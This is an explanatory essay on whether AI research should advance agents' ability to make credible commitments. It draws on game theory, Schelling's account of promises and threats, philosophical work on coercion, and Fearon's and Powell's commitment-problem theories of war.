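# Should AI Research Promote the Ability to Make Credible Commitments?

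## What credible commitment is and what promoting it would mean

A credible commitment is a promise that other people expect its maker to keep, usually because the maker can no longer back out or would lose something by doing so. A borrower who pledges a house as security makes a credible commitment to repay, and gets a cheaper loan as a result. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why some agreements hold and why others are never made, even though they would have benefited everyone involved.

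AI researchers have taken up credible commitment because software agents have begun to trade, buy and negotiate for people and firms, and because software may be able to bind itself in ways that people cannot. Cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare, has listed commitment since 2020 among the capabilities it might advance. But the same ability makes both promises and threats believable, and researchers have asked for just as long whether advancing it is wise.

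### Commitment and credibility

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that departing from it becomes impossible or significantly costly. The commitment is credible when the others concerned believe that its maker will follow through. The paper's AI example is a system that has credibly committed to erase any private information it receives. A firm might show such a system things it would never show a human negotiator, because people and organisations cannot reliably forget on request and may leak a secret years later.

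An agent can bind itself to an action without convincing others that it will follow through. A driver who has secretly disabled the brakes cannot stop, but other drivers won't make way because they don't know this. A good bluffer, meanwhile, is believed without being committed to anything. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, defines credibility a little more strictly than being believed, as whether one agent has *reason* to believe that another will do what it says. Much of the technical work involves supplying such reasons. AI systems start at a disadvantage because they lack the signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger. However, outsiders may be able to inspect their code or internal workings, and Clifton expects the credibility of an AI system's commitments to depend on how well others can interpret the system.

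A commitment device is whatever binds a party to its commitment. Such devices solve commitment problems, in which the parties miss a deal they all prefer because one cannot trust another to keep it later. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give an everyday example in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. A driver waiting for a parked car to pull out blocks the road for others who are also looking for a space. The driver would gladly let them past if they would leave the space alone, but they have no way to guarantee that, so everybody waits.

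### Two games

Two small games, each with two players and two choices, capture a good deal of the argument about commitment. In each cell below, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's, and higher is better. The Prisoner's Dilemma looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Yet both would get 2 if both cooperated, so moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least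 one party better off and nobody worse off. Talking does not get them to cooperate. As Dafoe and colleagues stress, the players already know everything about the game, and each has a reason to defect whatever the other announces.

Now suppose Row promises to cooperate if Column does and to defect otherwise, and some device enforces the promise. Column gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column cooperates and both end up with 2. The promise has to be conditional, because if Row had committed to cooperate regardless, Column would have defected and gotten 3, leaving Row with 0. The device must also be able to detect what Column has done or has committed to do before it fixes Row's move.

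In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve. Clifton gives it these payoffs:

| | Column yields | Column stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row stands firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This game has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. In each, one driver yields and the other stands firm, but the game doesn't determine which driver yields. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the other driver stands firm with probability q, yielding earns −q on average and standing firm earns (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. These are equal when q is 0.1, so each driver stands firm one time in ten, they crash one time in a hundred, and each has an average payoff of −0.1.

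An unconditional commitment wins this game. If Row visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, Column can choose only between −1 and −10, and swerves. Dafoe and colleagues present this as commitment averting a disaster, which is accurate but incomplete. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the promise raised both players from 1 to 2. Here Row's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to 1, while Column's falls from −0.1 to −1. The sum of the payoffs rises slightly because nobody crashes any more. Column has the same reason to throw out a steering wheel first, so a race to commit can end with both players at −10.

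### Kinds of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment "hard" if it removes an option. Their metaphor is burning one's boats, which leaves an invading force no way to retreat. A "soft" commitment keeps the option open but attaches a penalty, which has to exceed whatever its maker would gain by breaking the commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, once Column has cooperated, Row gains 1 by breaking the promise (3 instead of 2), so a deposit of more than 1, forfeited on breach, secures it. In Chicken, Row must prefer standing firm even when the other driver also stands firm. Yielding would then save Row 9, so Row has to stake more than 9. With these payoffs, a modest deposit is enough to support cooperation, but only something drastic makes the reckless stance believable. This doesn't hold in general, since some threats do very little harm to whoever carries them out.

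A single party can put a unilateral commitment into force, whereas a multilateral one, such as a contract, takes effect only once all its parties consent. Dafoe and colleagues tentatively suggest that the need for consent may tilt multilateral devices towards cooperation. An unconditional commitment fixes an action, while the content of a conditional one depends on events, on what others do, or on what others have committed to.

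The easiest commitments to make are unilateral and unconditional, because they require only a step that is hard to reverse. For example, when a large shop signs up as the anchor tenant of a new development, smaller tenants can plan around it. Unilateral *conditional* commitments are more powerful, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows, but much harder to construct. Dafoe and colleagues tentatively attribute this difficulty to having to commit to a more complex pattern of behaviour, and they suspect that most conditional commitment devices in use are multilateral.

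Commitments can be hard to classify as unilateral or multilateral. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state pledges to give all its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same pledge. Each pledge is unilateral and conditional, but once enough states have joined, the pledges together work like one unconditional multilateral commitment.

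### Commitment devices

Besides simple irreversible steps, Dafoe and colleagues name four classes of commitment device: reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. All four need some social or technical support.

A reputation serves as collateral. An eBay seller with thousands of good ratings, for example, stands to lose future sales by cheating one buyer. AI agents have no reputation by default, because whoever deploys them can easily create and discard them. Hammond and colleagues therefore point to unique identifiers for agents, which could let people link an agent to its record of conduct in past deals.

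Delegation means handing the decision to someone who is not tempted to back out. House buyers do this when they pay a deposit to an escrow agent, who passes it on only after the seller has met the terms. An autonomous AI agent could fill the same role. Hammond and colleagues note that such an agent could act on very complex conditions, which would help where an ordinary contract has gaps because its drafters could not foresee every case.

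The parties to a contract, such as a customer and a builder, expose themselves to a penalty for breach, which a court can enforce. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers money automatically under stated conditions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent could commit to paying another by writing and deploying such a program, whose terms the other agent can verify for itself. The paper notes that a smart contract can act only on facts that reach it in digital form, so an agreement about a building's appearance needs a reliable source to report what the building looks like. The paper also lists assurance contracts among the devices agents might use. In these contracts, which Kickstarter uses, backers pay only if enough other people pledge.

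Hardware can make a commitment physically binding. A shop safe with a time lock stays shut until morning, so the clerk can't open it early even if a robber demands it. AI agents could use trusted hardware, which consists of chips that resist tampering and can prove which program they are running. An agent on such a chip could show a negotiating partner that it will run the same program the partner has inspected, including the part that deletes confidential data. Dafoe and colleagues expect trusted hardware and smart contracts to let people delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments to machines without any central authority.

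### The agent's own ability and the devices around it

"Commitment ability" can mean a power of the agent itself. For example, an AI system might rewrite its own code, create a successor with fixed instructions, or make itself transparent enough for others to check what it will do. The term can also mean access to a device that someone else provides, which even quite a simple agent could use. Dafoe and colleagues count both as cooperative capabilities. Most of the capabilities they discuss are agents' cognitive skills, but they also include properties of hardware and institutions. Chan and colleagues instead distinguish changes to an AI system from "agent infrastructure", the technical systems and shared protocols outside it, which include commitment devices. They compare this to the difference in road safety between training drivers and installing traffic lights.

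A commitment that exists only in the agent lasts only as long as the user keeps the agent running, whereas money in escrow stays there after the agent is shut down. Chan and colleagues give the example of a device that alters a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it will take a certain action. The user can escape that commitment by shutting the agent down. An external device also usually has an operator, or at least a designer, who can decline to support some kinds of commitment, as courts already do. Clifton observes that the law typically does not let someone who makes a threat publicly ask to be imprisoned if they fail to carry it out, and wonders how much would change if people could commit to anything. An ability built into agents would come closer to that unrestricted condition, since no court or escrow company would be there to refuse.

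Being able to commit is also different from being inclined to. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research in the field, separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do) in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a description of one of its funding priorities. An agent with every commitment device available might still rarely commit, or might use poor judgment and commit to the wrong things.

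### What promotion would consist of

Researchers and their funders can promote the ability to make credible commitments by paying for work on it, training agents to use it, building commitment devices, or publishing results that others can apply.

Funders already offer money for work on commitment between AI agents, though for mixed purposes. In 2026 the Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org opened a joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, with grants of up to $1 million each. The Foundation's announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, mentions stress-testing the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that secure dealings between agents. Such grants probably promote the ability to commit indirectly, because people will rely more on a protocol that has survived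 testing, even though testing gives agents no new way to bind themselves. The call also draws on ARIA's case for infrastructure that would let agents make contracts at scale and without intermediaries. Building that infrastructure would extend the ability directly.

Training is a less developed route. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents in a graded series of environments that teach cooperation, and could vary how much help the agents get, including commitment devices.

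Chan and colleagues point out that companies have a market for devices that make agreements possible, and that private firms already sell escrow services. Some growth in commitment ability will therefore happen whatever researchers decide, and they control only what they add to it. *Cooperative AI*, an essay by a newcomer to the field, extends this point to cooperative capabilities in general, arguing that since others are developing them anyway, the field does better to study them and steer their development than to push all of them forward.

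Publishing may be the hardest form of promotion to control. Dafoe and colleagues want formal languages for specifying commitments, and algorithms that find the best course of action to commit to. Such an algorithm would help an extortionist as much as a negotiator. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, that a decision to publish or deploy is often irreversible. It advises researchers to err on the side of caution and to consult safety-minded colleagues first.

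The same unit explains differential development, the idea on which most proposals for a middle course rely. It means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. The standard example is cars, where the number of deaths depends partly on whether seat belts arrive before or after fast engines. For commitment, it would mean advancing the forms that mostly support bargains ahead of those that mostly support threats. The Foundation concedes that this is hard to do, because before the first accidents it might have been hard to foresee how much seat belts would matter. Hammond and colleagues also adopt the aim, but grant that nobody can in general isolate the beneficial uses completely. The Foundation still offers to fund research on whether differential development of cooperative capabilities is possible at all.

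### Two starting positions

The dispute goes back to two documents from 2020. Clifton's research agenda came out in January from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on avoiding conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton credits legally enforceable contracts with large gains from trade, but emphasizes the dangers of commitment. AI systems or their overseers might rush to commit to threats to improve their bargaining positions, as the drivers in Chicken rush to throw away their steering wheels. Research on credible commitment might also make threats more effective and more likely. Clifton leaves open what the main costs of greater commitment ability would be.

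Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, then proposed a whole research field in December. They wanted it to work on four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They acknowledged the objection that credible threats depend on commitment just as credible promises do. They responded with the hypothesis that large increases in cooperative competence, if widely distributed, tend on balance to make people better off.

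These groups overlap. By March 2022 Clifton worked for both the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and spoke on differential progress in the Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* seminars (2022). Clifton and several of Dafoe's co-authors also contributed to the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", a Cold War term for goods with both civilian and military applications. The people involved agree, then, that the ability can be used for good or harm. They have not settled whether research can advance the commitments that sustain bargains without also advancing those that make extortion work, or, if it cannot, whether the benefits of the bargains outweigh the harm of the extortion.

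## Promises and threats as two uses of one capacity

Long before the question came up for AI, economists had reason to doubt that anyone can gain the power to promise without also gaining the power to threaten. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book about bargaining and nuclear deterrence, Schelling (1960) treats promises and threats as "different aspects of the same tactic". In both, a party commits in advance to respond in a certain way to what the other side does.

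In Schelling's usage, to threaten is to declare that you will do something you would plainly rather not do when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser "I'll call the police" is willing to call, so Schelling calls this a warning. It works as soon as the trespasser believes it. "I'll shoot" is a threat, because most householders would be reluctant to shoot. The trespasser may guess this, so the threat needs some arrangement that would give the householder a reason to carry it out.

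People need promises when a bargain gives one side a reason to cheat. Schelling gives the example of corporations' legal "right" to be sued. Lawsuits hurt firms, but a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or find partners.

When a promise succeeds, the other side has done its part and the promiser has to deliver. A threatener faces a loss only if the threat fails, and must then either do the unwelcome thing or give up whatever was at stake. Someone who promises more than necessary therefore has to deliver the excess, whereas someone who threatens more than necessary loses nothing extra if the victim gives in. Schelling gives some reasons for restraint: a threat may be too monstrous to believe, it may fail, or it may be carried out by accident. But he rejects the view, which he found in the game theory of his time, that a threat must hurt the victim more than the threatener.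 A driver in a new car can get their way by threatening to hit an old one, provided the other driver believes the threat.

Many commitments contain both a promise and a threat. A government can't get spies to come forward just by vowing to hunt them without mercy, since a spy who confessed would suffer too. It also has to promise immunity to those who confess.

Klein and O'Flaherty (1993), in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*, formalized Schelling's account using game theory. The philosopher David Gauthier drew on an earlier version of that work in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), which compares assurances and threats as paths through a game. On his account, someone who gives an assurance hopes to reach the point where they must honour it, because the other side will already have helped, whereas someone who makes a threat hopes never to have to carry it out.

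### A bond that serves both

Suppose a buyer pays a seller 10 in advance for goods that are worth 15 to the buyer and cost the seller 6 to supply. If the seller delivers, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 4. But once paid, the seller does better by not delivering, so a buyer who foresees this won't pay.

Now suppose an extortionist demands 10 from the owner of a property worth 15 and threatens to destroy it otherwise, which would cost the extortionist 2. If the owner believes the threat, they will pay, because losing 10 is better than losing 15. But once the owner has refused, the extortionist would only lose 2 by destroying the property, so an owner who recognizes this will refuse.

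A bond fixes both problems. The seller and the extortionist each deposit 7 with a third party, who keeps the money if the depositor fails to do what they said they would.

| | Carries it out | Backs out, no bond | Backs out, bond of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, after payment | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Extortionist, after a refusal | −2 | 0 | −7 |

With the bond in place, the seller prefers to deliver, so the buyer pays. The extortionist likewise prefers to destroy the owner's property if not paid, so the owner pays too.

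The seller's bond has to exceed the 6 that delivery costs, while the extortionist's has to exceed only the 2 that destruction costs. Any bond large enough to secure the trade can therefore also make the threat credible, and a bond between 2 and 6 works only for the threat. A cap on the size of bonds would do harm here, because it would block the trade before it blocked the threat. If destruction cost the extortionist 9 instead, a bond of 7 would secure the trade without making the threat credible. So a cap can help against threats that would badly hurt the person carrying them out, like the one in Chicken, but it can't stop vandalism that costs the vandal little. Schelling found a similar pattern in a game where one player needs a penalty above 3 to make a threat believable and the other needs one above 4. If the only available penalty is between 3 and 4, only the first player can make a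 believable threat.

Threats can also be profitable when most owners refuse to pay. The seller spends 6 on every successful deal, but the extortionist spends nothing when an owner pays and 2 when one refuses. If a share p of owners pay, the extortionist's average return is 10p − 2(1 − p), or 12p − 2, which is positive once more than one owner in six pays. At exactly one in six, the extortionist breaks even by collecting 10 from one owner and spending 10 to destroy the property of the other five, who lose a total of 75. Even a successful extortion creates no new value, whereas each trade creates 9.

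### Extortion that needs a promise

An extortionist needs credible promises as well as credible threats. Schelling describes a robber whose rich victim has no cash. The robber can take a hostage while waiting for the money, but this works only if the family believes the hostage will be returned, and the robber has to return the hostage without getting caught. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet, but the two may find no way to make the oath binding.

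Ransomware attackers have the same difficulty as the seller. They use malicious software to encrypt a victim's files, then offer to sell the key. They lose nothing by withholding it, so they need no commitment device to make a refusal painful. But they do need a way to commit to handing over the key after they are paid, because by then they have little reason to help and may prefer to ask for more money. Decrypting a sample file proves that they hold the key, but not that they will hand it over. They rely on their reputation to persuade victims of that, and an escrow service that released the payment only when the files opened would suit them better.

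*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models extortion by a threatener who can't commit to anything. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threat extracts no money, as in the example without a bond. If carrying it out would benefit the threatener, success depends on whether the threatener can repeat the threat after the victim has paid, because a victim who expects a second demand has less reason to meet the first. Weak commitment thus protects victims by making the first kind of threat empty and by making payment less likely to end the demands in the second.

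Some ransomware gangs also copy the files and demand money not to publish them. The victim can't check whether a gang has deleted its copy. Hammond and colleagues describe an AI system that credibly commits to erase private information as an aid to negotiation. Such a system would also help a gang convince victims that it will delete the files, though the gang would still have to show that it had kept no other copy.

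A device that could support only promises would therefore still be useful to extortionists. Victims who have decided to pay would also benefit, because they would be surer of getting their data back. But that assurance would make more victims willing to pay, which would make attacks more profitable.

Even a victim's ability to promise can be dangerous, because it can make the victim worth threatening. Schelling's example is the compulsory secret ballot. Voters who can't prove how they voted can't sell their votes, but nobody can profitably threaten them either, because they couldn't prove that they had complied.

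### The no-deal baseline

One reply is that promises and threats can be told apart by what happens to someone who refuses. A buyer who refuses the seller ends up with 0, the same as if the seller had never called, while an owner who refuses the extortionist loses 15. A court or escrow company could therefore decline to back any commitment that would leave the other side worse off than if no commitment had been made.

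Philosophers have argued over such baselines since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). They need one because threats and offers have the same logical form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, "your money or your life" is robbery in a back alley but might be a life-saving offer from a drug company. One classifies a proposal by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber is making a threat because refusing him leads to harm, which is worse than the normal course of events. Turning down a travel agent only means going without a holiday, which is normal, so the agent is making an offer.

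Nozick defined the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected" course of events, but his best-known case shows that this definition is ambiguous. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

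That gives the right answer for the slave, but it is hard to extend to other cases. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the two baselines diverge. But if they always counted, according to the encyclopedia, an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay might be threatening them, since they would prefer free electricity. Past treatment is no better as a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a less attractive offer.

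In other cases the proposal passes the test and still looks coercive. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes a blackmailer who will report someone's crimes to the police unless they enrol in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, and it leaves the criminal no worse off than they are entitled to be. The same entry gives David Zimmerman's example of someone who offers a person a badly paid job while preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. The job improves on the person's present situation, but the employer helped to create that situation. Similarly, buying a ransomware gang's key can be better for the victim than leaving the files locked, but the gang locked them. The baseline therefore has to be set before the proposer began to interfere, and the parties may disagree about when that was.

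These disputes are a smaller problem for a judge, who can hear evidence, than for an automatic device. A smart contract can check whether a payment arrived but not what would have happened without the contract, so someone would have to supply that baseline, and both parties would have reasons to misstate it. Refusing to enforce some commitments also has side effects. Schelling notes that governments have long discouraged gambling by refusing to enforce gambling contracts, but that this can give great power to anyone who can enforce them privately, such as a racketeer.

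Even so, the test works well in blatant cases, such as the extortionist with the bond, and these may cause much of the harm. But someone has to apply it to each commitment, and it doesn't describe an ability that works only for promises.

### Keeping assurances and dropping failed threats

Gauthier looked for the difference between promises and threats in the agent's reasoning. In a story he adapted from David Hume, one farmer's crops ripen next week and a neighbour's a week later. Both would gain by helping each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so returning the neighbour's help would take effort and bring no benefit. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help. The first farmer could change the neighbour's mind with a sincere assurance, but people can't sincerely promise to do what they expect to have good reason not to do.

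Gauthier concludes that rational agents should ask whether honouring a commitment leaves them better off than if they had never made it, rather than judge each action only by its consequences. A farmer who gets help and returns it as promised does better than one who harvests alone, so it is rational to return the help. But someone who foolishly promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting an important job interview, would have done better to promise nothing, and so may rationally break the promise.

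Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass this test. In the bond example, a seller who delivers ends up with 4, compared with 0 for making no deal, and so delivers even without a bond. An extortionist whose demand is refused gets −2 by carrying out the threat, compared with 0 for never having made it, and so doesn't carry it out. Agents who know they wouldn't carry out a threat can't sincerely make it. If AI agents reasoned like this, and others could verify that they did, they could trade on their word alone but couldn't extort.

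Gauthier's own paper goes on to restore much of that half. He considers a harvest in which luck decides whether mutual help is worthwhile for the first farmer. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to that farmer. Mutual help is worth 8 with a probability of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, which averages 6.4, so giving the assurance looks worthwhile. But if the luck is bad, keeping the assurance leaves the farmer with 0 instead of 5, and the rule requires breaking it. The neighbour, who gets 10 from a kept promise, 0 from a broken one and 9 from not helping, now expects only 8 from helping and declines, so the rule prevents an arrangement from which both farmers would have expected to gain.

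To recover such deals, Gauthier lets agents judge whole policies. An agent may keep a promise that turned out badly if the policy of making and keeping such promises leaves it better off overall. But the same reasoning applies to threats. A firm may carry out a costly retaliation against a price-cutting rival because its general policy of retaliating is profitable. The extortionist with the bond could reason the same way, and would profit if more than one owner in six pays. Gauthier excludes only what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would harm the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could benefit it. He suggests that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people, but he grants that his account doesn't sharply distinguish assurances from threats.

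Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against Gauthier that a disposition can be worth having and still be irrational to act on. His main target is the versions of Gauthier's view that concern lasting dispositions. He imagines a castaway who has learned to ignore all threats, because a companion with a bomb would otherwise enslave him. One day the companion threatens to blow them both up unless the castaway hands over a coconut. Parfit argues that it would be absurd to die for a coconut, even if the disposition has saved the castaway's life before. He grants that standing by a commitment has some appeal for promises and makes little sense for threats. But if people may drop a disposition as soon as it stops serving them, they may also drop their trustworthiness just long enough to break a promise in secret.

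Developers could try to train an AI agent to keep its assurances but not carry out threats that have failed, without deciding which philosopher is right about rationality. Dafoe and colleagues warn, however, that learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce. The agent's owner would also have a reason to retrain it wherever a policy of threats would benefit the owner.

### Punishment as support for cooperation

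An agent that could never threaten would also have trouble cooperating. The bond in the example makes the seller's promise believable only because somebody will take 7 from a seller who cheats. Courts make contracts believable in much the same way. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the traditional case for this use of state power is that it lets people with no ties of affection or blood cooperate. Prosecution takes money and effort, often more than a single case is worth, and Schelling counts most of society's threats to prosecute among those that also hurt the threatener.

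Some punishment requires no threat in the strict sense. Schelling observes that parties often trust each other because they expect future dealings worth more than anything they could gain by cheating now. They can also divide a one-time deal into parts. For example, two donors who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does could pay in small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. If one stops, the other will gladly stop too. In Schelling's terms this is a warning rather than a threat, and the only punishment for cheating is the end of the deal.

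Walking away is less useful when the parties share something they can't divide. Gauthier describes two farmers who jointly maintain the lane that connects them to the public road. The one who lives further along stops contributing, knowing the other needs the lane and will maintain it regardless. The nearer farmer's only response is to threaten to let the lane fall into ruin, which would be the worst outcome for both. If the threat works, they go on sharing the upkeep. If each threat has to be justified separately, as in the first version of Gauthier's rule, the nearer farmer can't make the threat and ends up doing all the work.

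The no-deal baseline doesn't settle who is in the right. The nearer farmer would have maintained the lane anyway, so letting it decay makes the neighbour worse off and counts as a threat by that baseline. But the neighbour may not be entitled to the upkeep, in which case the farmer would only be ending a free service. A commitment device that couldn't be used to back the nearer farmer would protect a free rider, while allowing that use would require a judgement about who owes what.

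## Commitment problems as a cause of war

If the ability to make credible commitments helps extortionists as much as traders, the case for spreading it depends on how much good the additional commitments would do. The largest potential benefit is fewer wars. Governments have no court above them to enforce their agreements, and an influential theory in political science holds that they sometimes fight for that reason alone, even though both sides would prefer a deal and know it.

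### The split that both sides prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as territory. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> respectively. On average, war is then worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Any split that gives A more than p − c<sub>A</sub> but less than p + c<sub>B</sub> is better for both states than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

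Fearon illustrates this with two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31.

The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that the stake can be divided finely. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker who suffers the harm from war. Fearon thinks many real wars happen because leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he sets those wars aside to ask why a state that took all its own harm into account would ever fight.

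### Why states miss it

Fearon finds three logically coherent answers. One is private information. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they have reason to exaggerate both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders underrated Japan's army. Japan couldn't correct them because they had no reason to believe its claims about its strength, and revealing its war plans might have made winning harder.

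Another is the commitment problem, which can keep two states from a deal even when both know exactly where the bargaining range lies.

The remaining explanation is that some stakes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation the weakest, because states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that it isn't a separate explanation. Two states could draw lots for a throne, with the odds set to match their chances of winning a war, and avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. They don't because the loser of the draw could go to war anyway, which is a commitment problem.

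That leaves two causes, and Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information. If uncertainty were the whole explanation, fighting should stop once the two sides have learned each other's strength and resolve, yet many civil wars go on for years after that. Private information also poorly explains Britain's path to war in 1939. The British government became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that it could not accept what would satisfy Hitler, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him.

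### A rival that is growing stronger

The clearest commitment problem arises when power is shifting. Suppose A and B divide a stake of 1 in each of two periods, with B proposing each division. A would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole stake from then on.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
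| War now | 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Best peace B can credibly offer A | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| B bound to leave A 0.8 each period | 1.6 | 0.4 |

B can give A the entire first stake. But by the second period a war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so B will offer 0.2 then, whatever it promised earlier. A foresees this and attacks. B ends up with 0.3, although it would have settled for 0.4 if it could have committed to a deal.

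In this example, neither side is mistaken about the other or unusually greedy. Fearon stresses that A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. Raising the cost of war may not prevent it. If the cost to each side tripled to 0.3, A would get 1.3 from fighting now but only 1 from peace, because B would no longer need to offer it anything in the second period.

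The declining side also has a commitment problem. Fearon notes that if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. In the example, that threat isn't quite enough to prevent war. B would get 0.6 from a war in the second period, so it would give up at most 0.4 to avoid one, and A's total would reach only 1.4. But if war cost each side 0.2, B would give up as much as 0.5. A could then get 1.5 from peace, compared with 1.4 from attacking at once. B would be better off too, with 0.5 instead of 0.2. The ability to make threats can therefore sometimes prevent a war, and a device that supported only promises would not provide that benefit.

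Powell gives a general condition for when no credible peace is possible. Let M<sub>A</sub> and M<sub>B</sub> be what each side can secure by fighting, and V be everything there is to divide. If B is the rising side and future payoffs count in full, war follows when

M<sub>B</sub>(later) − M<sub>B</sub>(now) > V − M<sub>A</sub>(now) − M<sub>B</sub>(now).

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, B's war payoff rises by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, while the two would save 0.2 by not fighting.

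Expecting a long future together helps trading partners trust each other, but it makes the commitment problem between rivals worse when one side is growing stronger. The longer the other side expects to live with the new balance of power, the more it has to lose from waiting.

### Surprise attacks and strategic ground

Powell shows that the same condition covers two other routes to war that Fearon describes. One is an advantage to striking first. Suppose two equally strong states are dividing a stake worth 1. Each would win a war with probability 0.65 if it attacked first, and war does damage worth 0.1 to each. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 to either state, so a stable peace would have to give each at least 0.55, which adds up to more than the whole stake. Both would prefer an even split to an evenly matched war, which is worth only 0.4 to each, but neither can trust the other to keep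 to the split. A state that goes on negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so in effect lets power shift to the rival. The threat of retaliation may not deter an attack, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

States also bargain over things that make their owner stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought were necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

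This third route leads to war in fewer cases than it seems to. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, the two sides never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger state gains ground gradually instead. War requires a concession that shifts the balance sharply, such as the loss of a mountain pass. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, a single concession must raise the other side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If d is one fifth, that is 25 percentage points. Powell finds jumps that large less plausible.

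A war can also start without a shift in power, because deterring a rival costs money every year and a single war might look cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

### What AI systems could bind

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares a future in which no law is strong enough to govern several powerful AI systems to international relations today. It argues that if such systems could commit much better than governments can, they might avoid both wars and the constant expense of arming and watching each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state about to develop it would be an extreme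 case of B, and its rivals would have a very strong reason to attack early.

The two-period example suggests how large a penalty a commitment device would have to impose. Once the second period arrives, B can gain 0.6 by leaving A 0.2 instead of the promised 0.8, so an automatic penalty would have to exceed 0.6. A smaller penalty would be enough if B gave A more in the first period. If B gave A the whole first stake and promised 0.6 of the second, the totals would still be 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but B would gain only 0.4 by breaking the promise.

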